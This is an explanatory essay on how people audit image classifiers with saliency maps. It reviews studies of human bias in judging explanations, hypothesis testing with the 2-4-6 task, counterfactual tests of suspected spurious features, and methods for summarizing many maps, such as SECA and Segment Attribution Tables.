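Participants in HIVE's main task couldn't just agree with an explanation, because they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they were right 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When Kim and colleagues asked which species the model had predicted, participants identified it in 53.6 per cent of the cases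 where the model was wrong, so they could often tell from the maps which species it favoured even though they couldn't tell that it was mistaken.

Participants did slightly worse on ImageNet photographs when they also saw the name of the correct class. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have led them to favour the map that covered the object best. If so, knowing the answer encouraged them to confuse a map that looks right with one that shows what the model used.

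### Matching the map to one's own highlighting

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a study of text explanations by Pafla, Larson and Hancock, included people who saw no explanation. Its 136 participants judged whether answers to questions about short passages were correct. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and was told that all came from an AI, although people had written some. Participants accepted 95 per cent of the correct answers and 48 per cent of the wrong ones.

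Participants who saw saliency maps over the words of the passage judged 72 to 81 per cent of the answers correctly, depending on the type of map. Those who saw no map judged 79 per cent correctly, and the differences were not statistically significant. Across the whole experiment, nine out of ten misjudgements were cases where people accepted a wrong answer. People without a map made about as many mistakes as people with one, so a good part of this misplaced belief probably has nothing to do with maps. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

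The researchers call it "explanation confirmation bias" when people judge an explanation by whether it matches what they expected. In their study, participants rated maps that other people had drawn as better than maps from integrated gradients, a common gradient method, but only when the answer was correct. The researchers infer that participants shared an idea of which words should matter, but they did not test this directly by asking each participant to mark those words beforehand.

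Pafla, Larson and Hancock noticed that they had been judging machine maps in this way. They had also shown only the 15 highest-scoring words of each map, close to the average number people had highlighted, in the hope that the maps would look more human. The expectation therefore affected the maps before any participant saw them.

Participants did not judge better with explanations they liked more. The group with integrated gradients rated its maps as the least helpful but scored highest. Across participants, trust in the AI was negatively correlated with performance (−0.38). Some of that follows from the design, because distrust improves scores when half the answers are wrong. If the AI were nearly always right, the correlation could disappear or reverse.

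### When the belief comes first

Recchia and colleagues came closer to separating the two biases by recording beliefs at several points. They study scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do, and their experiments used written answers rather than saliency maps. In the experiment with more judgements, 106 participants each worked through 48 two-choice questions on surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, read an answer from the language model GPT-4, gave a new probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right 75 per cent of the time.

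Reading the model's answer shifted participants' views towards it. They grew more confident in it after researching the question, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims may have raised confidence in its conclusion. Automation bias can explain why participants adopted the answer, and confirmation bias can explain why further evidence strengthened a false belief. The experiment also can't rule out that some of the questions had misleading evidence online.

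Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference. Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with it and 74 per cent without it. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI were also right 73 per cent of the time, but that group is too small for a firm comparison.

In a separate experiment with 192 participants, half read arguments for both possible answers before questioning a language model. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In a comparison that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong and moved less towards its answer. Considering the opposite answer may therefore help in the cases that matter most to a reviewer, but the researchers did not find the same benefit from the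 research questions.

### Does it matter which maps come first?

A reviewer who opens several maps in a row may also form an opinion from the first few and let it shape how they interpret the rest. Earlier studies of this effect had mixed results. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Nourani and colleagues in which people distrusted a system if they saw its errors first and relied on it too much if they saw correct outputs first. Honeycutt and colleagues had found no such effect across several sessions.

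Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments with 713 participants in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide when the boxes would be wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images. The model's box was right in 60 per cent of them. For one group, the rate rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40, and for the third it stayed constant. The participants' own boxes overlapped with the true position by an average of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 in the three groups. The order had a clear effect only when the model's box was wrong on a difficult image. In those cases, participants' final boxes overlapped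 with the model's by 19 per cent in the group that saw most of the errors early, and by 24 per cent in the other two. Ratings of trust and perceived accuracy did not differ between the groups.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, the model was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, and agreement with the model and stated trust in it were nearly the same across the three groups. The accuracy of participants' boxes differed by at most 2 percentage points for wrong placements.

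These results are reassuring about fatigue and first impressions in a task where people can see the right answer. Participants only had to decide whether the box was where they would have put it, which they knew once they found the face. The classifier was fictitious, so there was no fact about what it had used. A reviewer who sees a highlighted cactus can't judge the explanation by where they would have put the highlight, because the cactus may be exactly what the model used. The small effect on difficult images hints that order could matter more when the map is ambiguous.

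### Writing the meaning down and testing it

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose testing the meaning that a person reads into a map. In their example, a clinician sees maps that highlight fat in the liver and concludes that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver, perhaps because the clinician recognises it. Semantic match means that the explanations correspond to the concept the person has in mind.

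For the woodpecker, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The reviewer states his reading as a sentence of the form "if A, then B". If the photograph shows a gila woodpecker and the model names it correctly, then the map highlights mainly the bird.
2. He defines both parts so that a program can check them. Each photograph needs a box or outline around the bird, and "mainly" might become "at least 60 per cent of the map's total".
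3. The program computes the map for every photograph that meets condition A, including those that played no part in suggesting the idea.
4. The reviewer compares the maps with the sentence.

If $e_{ip}$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ of image $i$, the share of the map that falls on the bird is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{bird}_i} |e_{ip}|}{\sum_{p} |e_{ip}|}$$

The simplest result is the proportion of images with $s_i \geq 0.6$. But this treats a share of 59 per cent as a failure and one of 61 as a success, and it hides how far the maps spread. Cinà and colleagues therefore pick a reference image $c$ that satisfies the sentence and calculate the median distance of all maps from it:

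$$\mathrm{MD} = \operatorname{median}_i\, |s_i - s_c|$$

A small value means that most maps resemble one that fits the reading. They repeat this with different reference images so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. They also calculate the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen map that fits the sentence is closer to the reference than one that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give.

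The test on text was the most persuasive because the researchers had planted the fault. They trained one language model on passages in which the answer was always in the first sentence, and another on passages with answers spread throughout. They explained both with SHAP, which divides a model's output among the parts of its input. For the biased model, the median distance stayed small even when the hypothesis required half of the total contribution to fall on the first sentence. For the other model, the distance grew and varied far more, so the procedure could be used to distinguish the two models.

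The results on images need more interpretation. One network had to decide whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in the picture, and it was right 91.5 per cent of the time. Little of the maps' total fell on the red shape, and usually less than half fell on the red, largest and smallest shapes together. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations. They may be right, but the share doesn't account for the shapes' sizes. For example, a shape that covers 3 per cent of the picture and receives 6 per cent of the total gets twice what an evenly spread map would give it.

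The same problem affects their test on photographs of vehicles and animals, where they conclude that the model focuses on the object. When the reference maps had at least 90 per cent of their total inside the object's box, the median distance was about 0.45, so a typical map had roughly half its total inside the box. An evenly spread map would do as well if the box filled half the photograph. The AUC can also be misleading, because it is 1 by construction when the distance and the threshold both come from $s_i$ and the reference is the map with the largest share.

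The procedure requires a box or outline for every object of interest in every image. Existing datasets may supply these, but a new audit usually has to create them. The procedure also assumes that the maps are faithful to the model, and it tests only where the highlight falls. If the clinician's maps all mark the liver, the model may still be responding to something other than fat. Cinà and colleagues tested the procedure on models, with SHAP as the only explanation method, and did not test whether people who use it reach better conclusions.

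The method also leaves room for the bias it is meant to prevent. In a test on a small table of artificial data, Cinà and colleagues first got a median distance of 0.20. They noticed that an irrelevant variable was inflating it and removed that variable from the distance, which lowered the median to 0.09. They had a good reason, because they had built the data and knew which variable was irrelevant to the hypothesis, but a reviewer of a real classifier doesn't know that. A reviewer who adjusts the box, the threshold or the distance until their reading passes should test the final version on images they have not yet used.

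## Searching for faults and testing a suspicion

Suppose a reviewer has opened a few maps from the bird classifier and seen the cactus highlighted in two of them. He suspects that the model recognises gila woodpeckers by the cactus, and he opens more pictures with cacti to make sure. If the cactus is highlighted again, he will feel more certain, although these pictures may be unable to show that he is wrong.

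### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960) studied this habit in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down further sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

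Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The wrong rules were nearly always too narrow, most often "increasing by two". A student who believed that rule might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. The answer would be "yes" each time, because every set that increases by two also increases. Only a set that breaks the student's own rule, such as 1, 2, 10, could reveal the mistake.

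The six successful students tried 8.0 sets on average before announcing a rule, and the 22 others tried 3.7. For every set that fitted an idea they had written down, the successful students tried an average of 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. When Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in more than half of cases, and three students later announced the same rule in different words.

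### When to open more cactus pictures

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a general habit of making positive tests, and that the habit is often sensible. A positive test checks a case where the hypothesis predicts the effect, such as a picture with a cactus. A negative test checks a case where the hypothesis predicts no effect, such as a picture without one. Which kind of test can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis differs from the truth, which the reviewer doesn't know in advance.

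| What really makes the model predict "gila woodpecker" | The cactus suspicion is | Can a picture with a cactus refute it? | Can a picture without a cactus refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any green plant | too narrow | No | Yes |
| Only tall cacti with arms | too broad | Yes | No |
| A desert background, with or without a cactus | partly right | Yes | Yes |

Wason designed his task to match the first row. A reviewer in that position who opens only cactus pictures can't discover that any green plant has the same effect, no matter how many he opens.

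In other situations cactus pictures are the efficient choice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test photographs contain a cactus, that the model predicts "gila woodpecker" for 100, and that 80 photographs are in both groups. Then 20 of the 100 cactus pictures contradict the suspicion, and so do 20 of the 900 others. A random cactus picture has a 20 per cent chance of refuting the suspicion, and a random picture without a cactus has a 2.2 per cent chance. In general, if the cases that fit the hypothesis and the cases that show the effect each make up a share $h$ of the total, a positive test is

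$$\frac{1-h}{h}$$

times as likely to refute a wrong hypothesis as a negative test. With $h = 0.1$, that is nine times. Positive tests are therefore a good way to start when the effect is rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the effect does.

If the model responds to any green plant, the second condition fails. Suppose it predicts "gila woodpecker" for 300 photographs with green plants, including all 100 with a cactus. No picture with a cactus can refute the suspicion, but 200 of the 900 pictures without one would. The reviewer would do even better to open the pictures that the model classified as gila woodpeckers and look for a cactus, because 200 of these 300 have none. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, since it starts from cases where the effect occurred. It takes little extra effort, because the model has already classified every picture.

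They also describe a version of Wason's task that made people much more successful. The experimenters labelled each set of numbers DAX if it fit Wason's original rule and MED if it didn't. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and made positive tests of each. A reviewer could do something similar by writing down a rival to his suspicion, such as "the model responds to any green plant", and looking for pictures where the rival predicts the effect.

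### Faults that participants had to find for themselves

All of this assumes that the reviewer already has a suspicion. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) examined whether saliency maps help people notice a faulty model in the first place. The 54 participants played quality testers at an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and a set of maps (plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients), and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

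Participants gave the sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and a model whose top layer had random weights. But they mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason, and rarely the maps. They were less sure about a model that relied on a spurious background. Its medians were 2, 2 and 3, the ratings varied more, and some participants still recommended it. Most of them had noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected.

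A test without participants suggests that the maps were mostly good enough to show this fault. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The network could then tell empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy. They compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, using an index of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. Against a more lenient ideal map, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

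The researchers point out that participants may have relied on predictions because they could judge dog breeds for themselves. Someone reviewing a model that reads X-rays may have to depend more on the maps while knowing less about what they should highlight.

### Known and unknown faults

In a later study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, varied whether participants knew what to look for. They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. There were 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and they rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, and a method that lists the training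 images with the most influence on a prediction. In a control condition, participants saw only predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

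No method led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model, though the explanations made them more doubtful, with a median rating of 3 compared with 4 for predictions alone. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected it. Some of that rejection may have been general wariness, because informed participants with TCAV also rated the sound model one point lower. With SmoothGrad, the warning did not change the medians.

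Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations without participants. They planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. When a picture contained the tag, the maps highlighted it if the model relied on it, but often also if the model did not. For dog photographs with a tag, the similarity between plain gradient maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it. For hand X-rays, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence at best that the model uses it. The blurred background was hard to detect from the maps, even for someone who knew about it.

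An uninformed reviewer may never open a picture with the tag. For pictures without it, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's maps with the sound model's. Three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, mostly weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. But a reviewer usually has only one model, and without a sound one to compare it with, he can't tell that its maps are unusual. Nothing in a picture without a tag would make him think of tags, either.

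Adebayo and colleagues' advice on saliency maps is therefore about confirming a visible fault that somebody already suspects. They recommend computing maps on pictures that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with it. A reviewer given the warning in the second study knows what to look for. Without such a warning, the reviewer must first come across pictures that contain the signal, then recognise it as something the model shouldn't use. In demonstrations such as the wolves in the snow, the researchers skipped this work because they already knew about the snow and chose pictures that displayed it.

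### Naming a feature and predicting the output

Someone who has found the right feature may still not know what the model will do with the next picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge. They asked 64 participants with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples from the training set: six where the network had found the animal, three where it had missed it and three where it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples.

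Participants with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for participants without maps, a difference that was just significant ($p = 0.045$). The maps had a much larger effect on which features people said the network was sensitive to. Participants with maps said less about colour or background and more about parts that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. They named such parts in 83.9 per cent of their answers, compared with 54.6 per cent for participants without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may lead people to neglect properties of the whole picture, such as its contrast, which cannot be shown by highlighting a group of pixels.

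Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4 per cent of the network's correct detections but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in 42.9 per cent. Misses were hard to predict partly because the network had found little evidence of the animal, so the maps showed very little. The results for each type of error are tentative, because the researchers did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no pictures in which the network correctly reported no animal.

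These participants might have done better with clearer maps. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) therefore included an "oracle", an artificial map they drew by simple rules to point to the right answer. They assigned each of 43 people with machine-learning experience to one of seven settings. One setting had no explanation. The other six used one of three kinds of map (SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle), shown either with the 32 training examples only or with the test questions too.

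In one task, participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from badly labelled pictures and mostly detected cars. For each new photograph, participants chose the model more likely to be right. In the other task, they saw a photograph and a copy with a large blurred region, and predicted whether the blur would change a model's output.

| Setting | Chose the better model | Predicted the effect of blur |
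|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the first row was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but with about six people in each setting, the study could have missed even fairly large effects. Participants in the last row got about a quarter of the questions wrong when choosing between models, even though they had a map that always revealed the answer. They had to work out the rule behind the highlighting themselves, and they came up with very different rules.

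In descriptions written afterwards, 41.7 per cent of participants who saw the oracle mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, against 16.7 per cent of those who saw no explanation, but their choices were not significantly better. In the blur task, the model's prediction never changed for a picture in which it had found no bus or train. This simple pattern appeared in 83.3 per cent of descriptions from people without maps and 12.5 per cent of those from people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every picture concentrated on reading it and didn't compare pictures. The groups were so small that 83.3 per cent probably means five people out of six, so the result is a reason to look for this effect elsewhere but not proof of it.

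### From a reading to a claim that can fail

A reviewer who has a suspicion, whether from a map or from a list of mistakes, still has to test it, and researchers often skip this step. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* looked at 90 papers on agents that learn by trial and error. In 11 of them, it found a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour that cited saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also explained what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further evidence. One was supported by more maps from further runs of the game, and the other two by changes to the picture, such as adding an object.

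The paper recommends writing each claim in a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concept}\}\text{ is salient} \Rightarrow \text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation}\}\text{ resulting in }\{\text{behaviour}\}$$

The last part commits the researcher to something that can turn out false, unlike a claim that the agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The next step is to change only the thing the claim is about. The researchers did this with ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets them edit the state of the game, so that the game itself draws the new screen. Covering pixels with grey is poorly suited to this because it produces a screen the game could never show. The researchers also warn against "fat-hand" changes, which alter more than intended. They tested three claims about agents that had learned to play two games.

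The first game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the agent was aiming at the tunnel, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. The highlight grew stronger when the researchers shifted the bricks to the right but weaker when they shifted them to the left. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore it. The highlight therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

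The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often highlighted as strongly as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it as a guide for moving around the board. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and compared 50 runs of each with unaltered play. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died earlier. But the highlighting of the score hardly changed, and the changes in highlighting correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The score did affect how the agent played, but the strength of the highlighting gave almost no indication of how much.

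Enemies near the player also seemed to be more salient than distant ones, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. The researchers first checked this by measuring distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. For two of the five enemies, the correlation was weak but in the expected direction, at almost −0.3. For the other three, it was close to zero or slightly positive. When the researchers then moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04. The pattern they had seen while watching the maps was not there, and the first measurements had already given strong reason to doubt it.

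The three claims concern one type of agent, and the researchers picked them because they looked atypical, interesting or popular, so the results can't show how often interpretations of maps are wrong. Two of the tests measured only the map. If the highlight doesn't follow the tunnel, the agent may not aim at tunnels, or it may aim at them and the map may fail to show it. The score test avoids this ambiguity because it measured how the agent played.

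### Testing the cactus

A reviewer of an image classifier can do the same by counting predictions. In the recommended form, his claim might be that cacti are salient, so the model has learned to treat a cactus as a sign of a gila woodpecker, and will therefore give that name to other birds beside a cactus. He can test the last part without a map:

1. He writes down the claim and the result that would refute it, for example that a cactus changes fewer than 10 more predictions out of 100 than a control object does.
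2. He takes 100 photographs of other species that contain no cactus and that the model does not classify as gila woodpeckers.
3. He makes three copies of each, with a cactus, a green shrub or a grey rock in the same place and at the same size, and without covering the bird.
4. He counts how many copies of each kind the model classifies as gila woodpeckers.

The shrub and the rock are control changes. If he added only the cactus, he would get the same result from three very different models:

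| Added object | Model relies on cacti | Model relies on green plants | Any added object confuses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |
| Green shrub | No change | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |
| Grey rock | No change | No change | Prediction changes |

If 70 pictures switch to "gila woodpecker" with the cactus, 66 with the shrub and 5 with the rock, the original suspicion was too narrow. The reviewer could not have learned this from cactus pictures alone, however many he tested.

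Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of count to make sure that their faulty models really were faulty. Their "spurious score" is the probability that adding a signal $s$ to a picture turns the prediction into the class $j$ that goes with the signal, for pictures that the model had assigned to another class:

$$SC_{s,j} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } s) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of their signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. The normal models hardly reacted to the same tag, so they could rule out that the tag disturbs every network. A reviewer with only one model cannot make this comparison, so he needs the rock instead.

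Adding a cactus shows whether it is enough to produce the prediction. To find out whether the cactus is necessary, the reviewer has to remove cacti from woodpecker photographs, fill the space with background and, as a control, replace an equally large piece of the picture elsewhere. The two tests can give different results. If the bird's head is also enough for a confident prediction, removing the cactus won't change the prediction, even in a model that labels every sparrow beside a cactus a gila woodpecker, so a reviewer who only removed cacti would miss this fault.

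The reviewer can use the same procedure to test for a blurred background, which the maps failed to reveal, but he has to think of blur first. Then he only needs to blur the backgrounds and count the predictions that change.

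## Building a summary from many explanations

A reviewer who opens maps one at a time is slow to form suspicions worth testing and gets only an impression of how common each fault is. A summary explanation can help with both problems. To make one, a program computes a map for every photograph, or for a large random sample, and condenses the maps into something a person can read in a few minutes.

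There are two main ways to summarize many explanations. One is to name parts of the pictures, such as "cactus" or "wing", and measure how much of the maps' highlighting falls on each. The other is to have a program group similar maps, then work out what the maps in each group have in common.

### Measuring one suspected feature

Doctors often mark biopsy sites in ink, so ink appears in many photographs of skin lesions. A network that learns to diagnose lesions from these photographs may come to rely on the ink. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) measured this reliance with 12,563 photographs in seven classes, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

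Their method needs a mask for each photograph, which records the pixels that belong to the ink. Drawing thousands of masks by hand would take too long, so they made 300 with simple rules about colour and brightness, choosing the best of three versions for each photograph by eye. They then trained a second network on these masks to mark the ink in the other photographs. For a photograph $X$ with ink pixels $A(X)$, they averaged the values $g_p(X)$ of the saliency map over the ink:

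$$m(X) = \frac{1}{|A(X)|}\sum_{p \in A(X)} g_p(X)$$

Averaging $m(X)$ over all photographs with the same diagnosis gives the "global saliency" of ink for that diagnosis.

An average over photographs makes sense only if a value such as 0.3 means the same in each of them. One of the two explanation methods that Pfau and colleagues used appears to have a property called completeness, meaning the values in a map add up to the model's confidence in its prediction. If the confidence is 0.8 and the values on the ink add up to 0.2, the ink accounts for a quarter of the confidence. Grad-CAM, the other method, lacks this property, so its values need rescaling before they are averaged. Pfau and colleagues also tried a measure that ignores the scale, the share of a photograph's most highlighted pixels that lies on ink. With Grad-CAM, this measure gave much the same result as the average, but with the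 other method it did not.

The maps highlighted ink more for melanoma than for most other diagnoses. The training data do not easily explain this, because ink appeared in 58 per cent of the melanoma photographs and in 66 to 76 per cent of those in four of the other six classes. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the model confuses ink with dark skin pigment, but did not test this.

Two checks support the suspicion that the model uses ink. First, the researchers measured the model's accuracy as they gradually included photographs with more saliency on ink. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth (rank correlation 0.81), and fell for the other diagnoses (−0.89). This is expected if the model treats ink as evidence for those two conditions, in which case some of its correct melanoma diagnoses are hidden failures. Second, they replaced everything except the ink with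 a uniform colour. The model still made the same prediction for 52 per cent of the photographs. A model trained on data in which ink was equally common in every class switched to "other" for 79 per cent of them, which is a more sensible response to a picture without a lesion.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) object that a reviewer can interpret a global saliency of 15 only by comparing it with the figure for another part of the picture, such as the lesion, or for another model. They also point out that the method can't reveal a feature nobody has thought of, because somebody has to supply the masks.

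### People name what the maps highlight

Balayn and colleagues summarized their bird classifier with a method called SECA, which doesn't require the reviewer to choose a feature in advance. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer draws a random sample of test photographs, with the same number from each class, and computes a saliency map for each.
2. Crowd workers, recruited online for small tasks, name what they see in the highlighted areas. They can name things ("cactus"), properties ("green") or both together ("green cactus").
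3. A program reconciles the labels and arranges them in a table with one row for each photograph and one column for each feature.
4. Rule mining, an automatic search for combinations that often occur together, finds the features that go with each predicted class.

A few rows of the table might look like this:

| Photograph | Cactus | Wing | Green | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | gila woodpecker |
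| 2 | yes | yes | no | gila woodpecker |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | monk parakeet |
| 4 | no | yes | no | downy woodpecker |

In a larger table with the same pattern, the search might connect "cactus" with gila woodpeckers and "green and wing" with monk parakeets. Each feature or combination comes with several scores. In an example from Balayn and colleagues, the model used the cactus in 20 of 100 images, so the frequency of the cactus is 20 per cent. Five of those 20 predictions were correct, so the accuracy given the cactus is

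$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

The third score, typicality, measures how strongly a feature distinguishes one predicted class from the others. It is high for the cactus if the cactus goes with every image classified as a gila woodpecker and with no image of another class. It is low for the wing if the model uses wings for every species. The phi coefficient, a standard correlation for yes-or-no data, can illustrate the idea. Imagine that the model assigned ten of 100 images to the gila woodpecker, and that the counts were:

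| | Classified as gila woodpecker | Classified as another species |
|---|---|---|
| Cactus highlighted | 10 | 10 |
| Cactus not highlighted | 0 | 80 |

The coefficient is

$$\frac{10 \times 80 - 10 \times 0}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 10 \times 90}} = 0.67$$

It would be 1 if the cactus were highlighted only in the ten images classified as gila woodpeckers. It would be 0 for a wing highlighted in half the images of every class.

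SECA also calculates scores within a single class, and the reviewer has to keep these separate from the overall scores. In the table above, the overall frequency of the cactus is 20 per cent, but its frequency within the images classified as gila woodpeckers is 100 per cent. Someone who read only the overall figure might think the cactus was a minor problem. The overall figures also describe a sample with equal numbers from each class, and the mix may be very different when the model is in use.

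None of these scores measures whether a feature is legitimate. Balayn and colleagues give an example in which the model is right 90 per cent of the time when it uses the cactus and 20 per cent of the time when it uses the breast and belly. A reviewer who judged features by accuracy would prefer the cactus. To look for hidden failures, a reviewer can use their tool to calculate the scores for correct predictions only, then ask which of the common features a bird expert would accept.

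The main drawback of SECA is that people have to label every map in the sample, and label them again if the developer retrains the model, because the maps will change. A reviewer who wants to distinguish groups of feathers, rather than just "wing", needs more detailed labels. An advantage is that the people who interpret the maps don't have to know what the reviewer suspects. They may still share the reviewer's idea of what a bird classifier should rely on, and label ambiguous highlights accordingly.

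### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens replace the crowd workers with a segmentation model, a network that divides a picture into regions and names them. They call the result a Segment Attribution Table, or SAT. Making one takes five steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for each photograph, with any method.
2. Have the segmentation model mark named segments in the photograph, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark".
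3. Average the map's values over each segment.
4. Write one row for each segment, with its name, average, total, size and position, and rank the segments of the photograph by their averages.
5. Combine the tables of all photographs.

If segment $i$ consists of the $Z_i$ pixels in the set $M_i$, and $A_p$ is the value of the map at pixel $p$, the attribution of the segment is

$$|\bar{a}_i| = \left|\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{p \in M_i} A_p\right|$$

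This is the same average that Pfau and colleagues computed for ink, but applied to every named part. In some maps, negative values mark evidence against a class. Because the formula takes the absolute value after averaging, positive and negative values within a segment cancel. If half of a horse's mane has a value of 0.04 and the other half −0.04, the mane gets 0, although both halves may have affected the prediction. Hinns and Martens chose this order so that segments with a consistent signal would rank above noisy ones.

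Ranking segments by their average also favours small, intensely highlighted ones. A watermark of 500 pixels with an average of 0.05 has a total of 25, while a background of 30,000 pixels with an average of 0.002 has a total of 60. The watermark ranks first by average but second by total, so a reviewer concerned about backgrounds should look at both columns.

Combining the tables involves another choice, because a segment may appear in only some of the photographs. Relative aggregation averages over the photographs in which the segment appears. Absolute aggregation counts a missing segment as zero. Take 100 photographs that all show eyes, 20 of which have a watermark:

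| Segment | Photographs that contain it | Average where present | Relative aggregation | Absolute aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Eyes | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The relative figure measures how strongly the map highlights a watermark when there is one, and it ranks the watermark first. The absolute figure also reflects how common watermarks are, and it ranks the eyes first. The relative figure is more useful for finding rare faults, provided the reviewer also sees the support, which is 20 photographs here. With a support of two, a high figure could be due to chance.

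In one of Hinns and Martens' tables, for a model that had learned to rely on a watermark, the relative figures were 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. These figures have no unit, but their ratios show that the average per pixel was 2.6 times as high for the watermark as for the mane, and about ten times as high as for the hooves.

### What the tables revealed

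Hinns and Martens first made tables for the well-known network VGG16, using 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They asked ChatGPT for twelve parts likely to be typical of each class, edited the lists, and used the segmentation model to search for those parts. The most important segment for Chihuahuas was the eyes, and the other top segments were also parts of the face. This is reassuring, but they had discarded photographs with wrong labels or several plausible subjects, so the tables describe the model's behaviour on clear cases.

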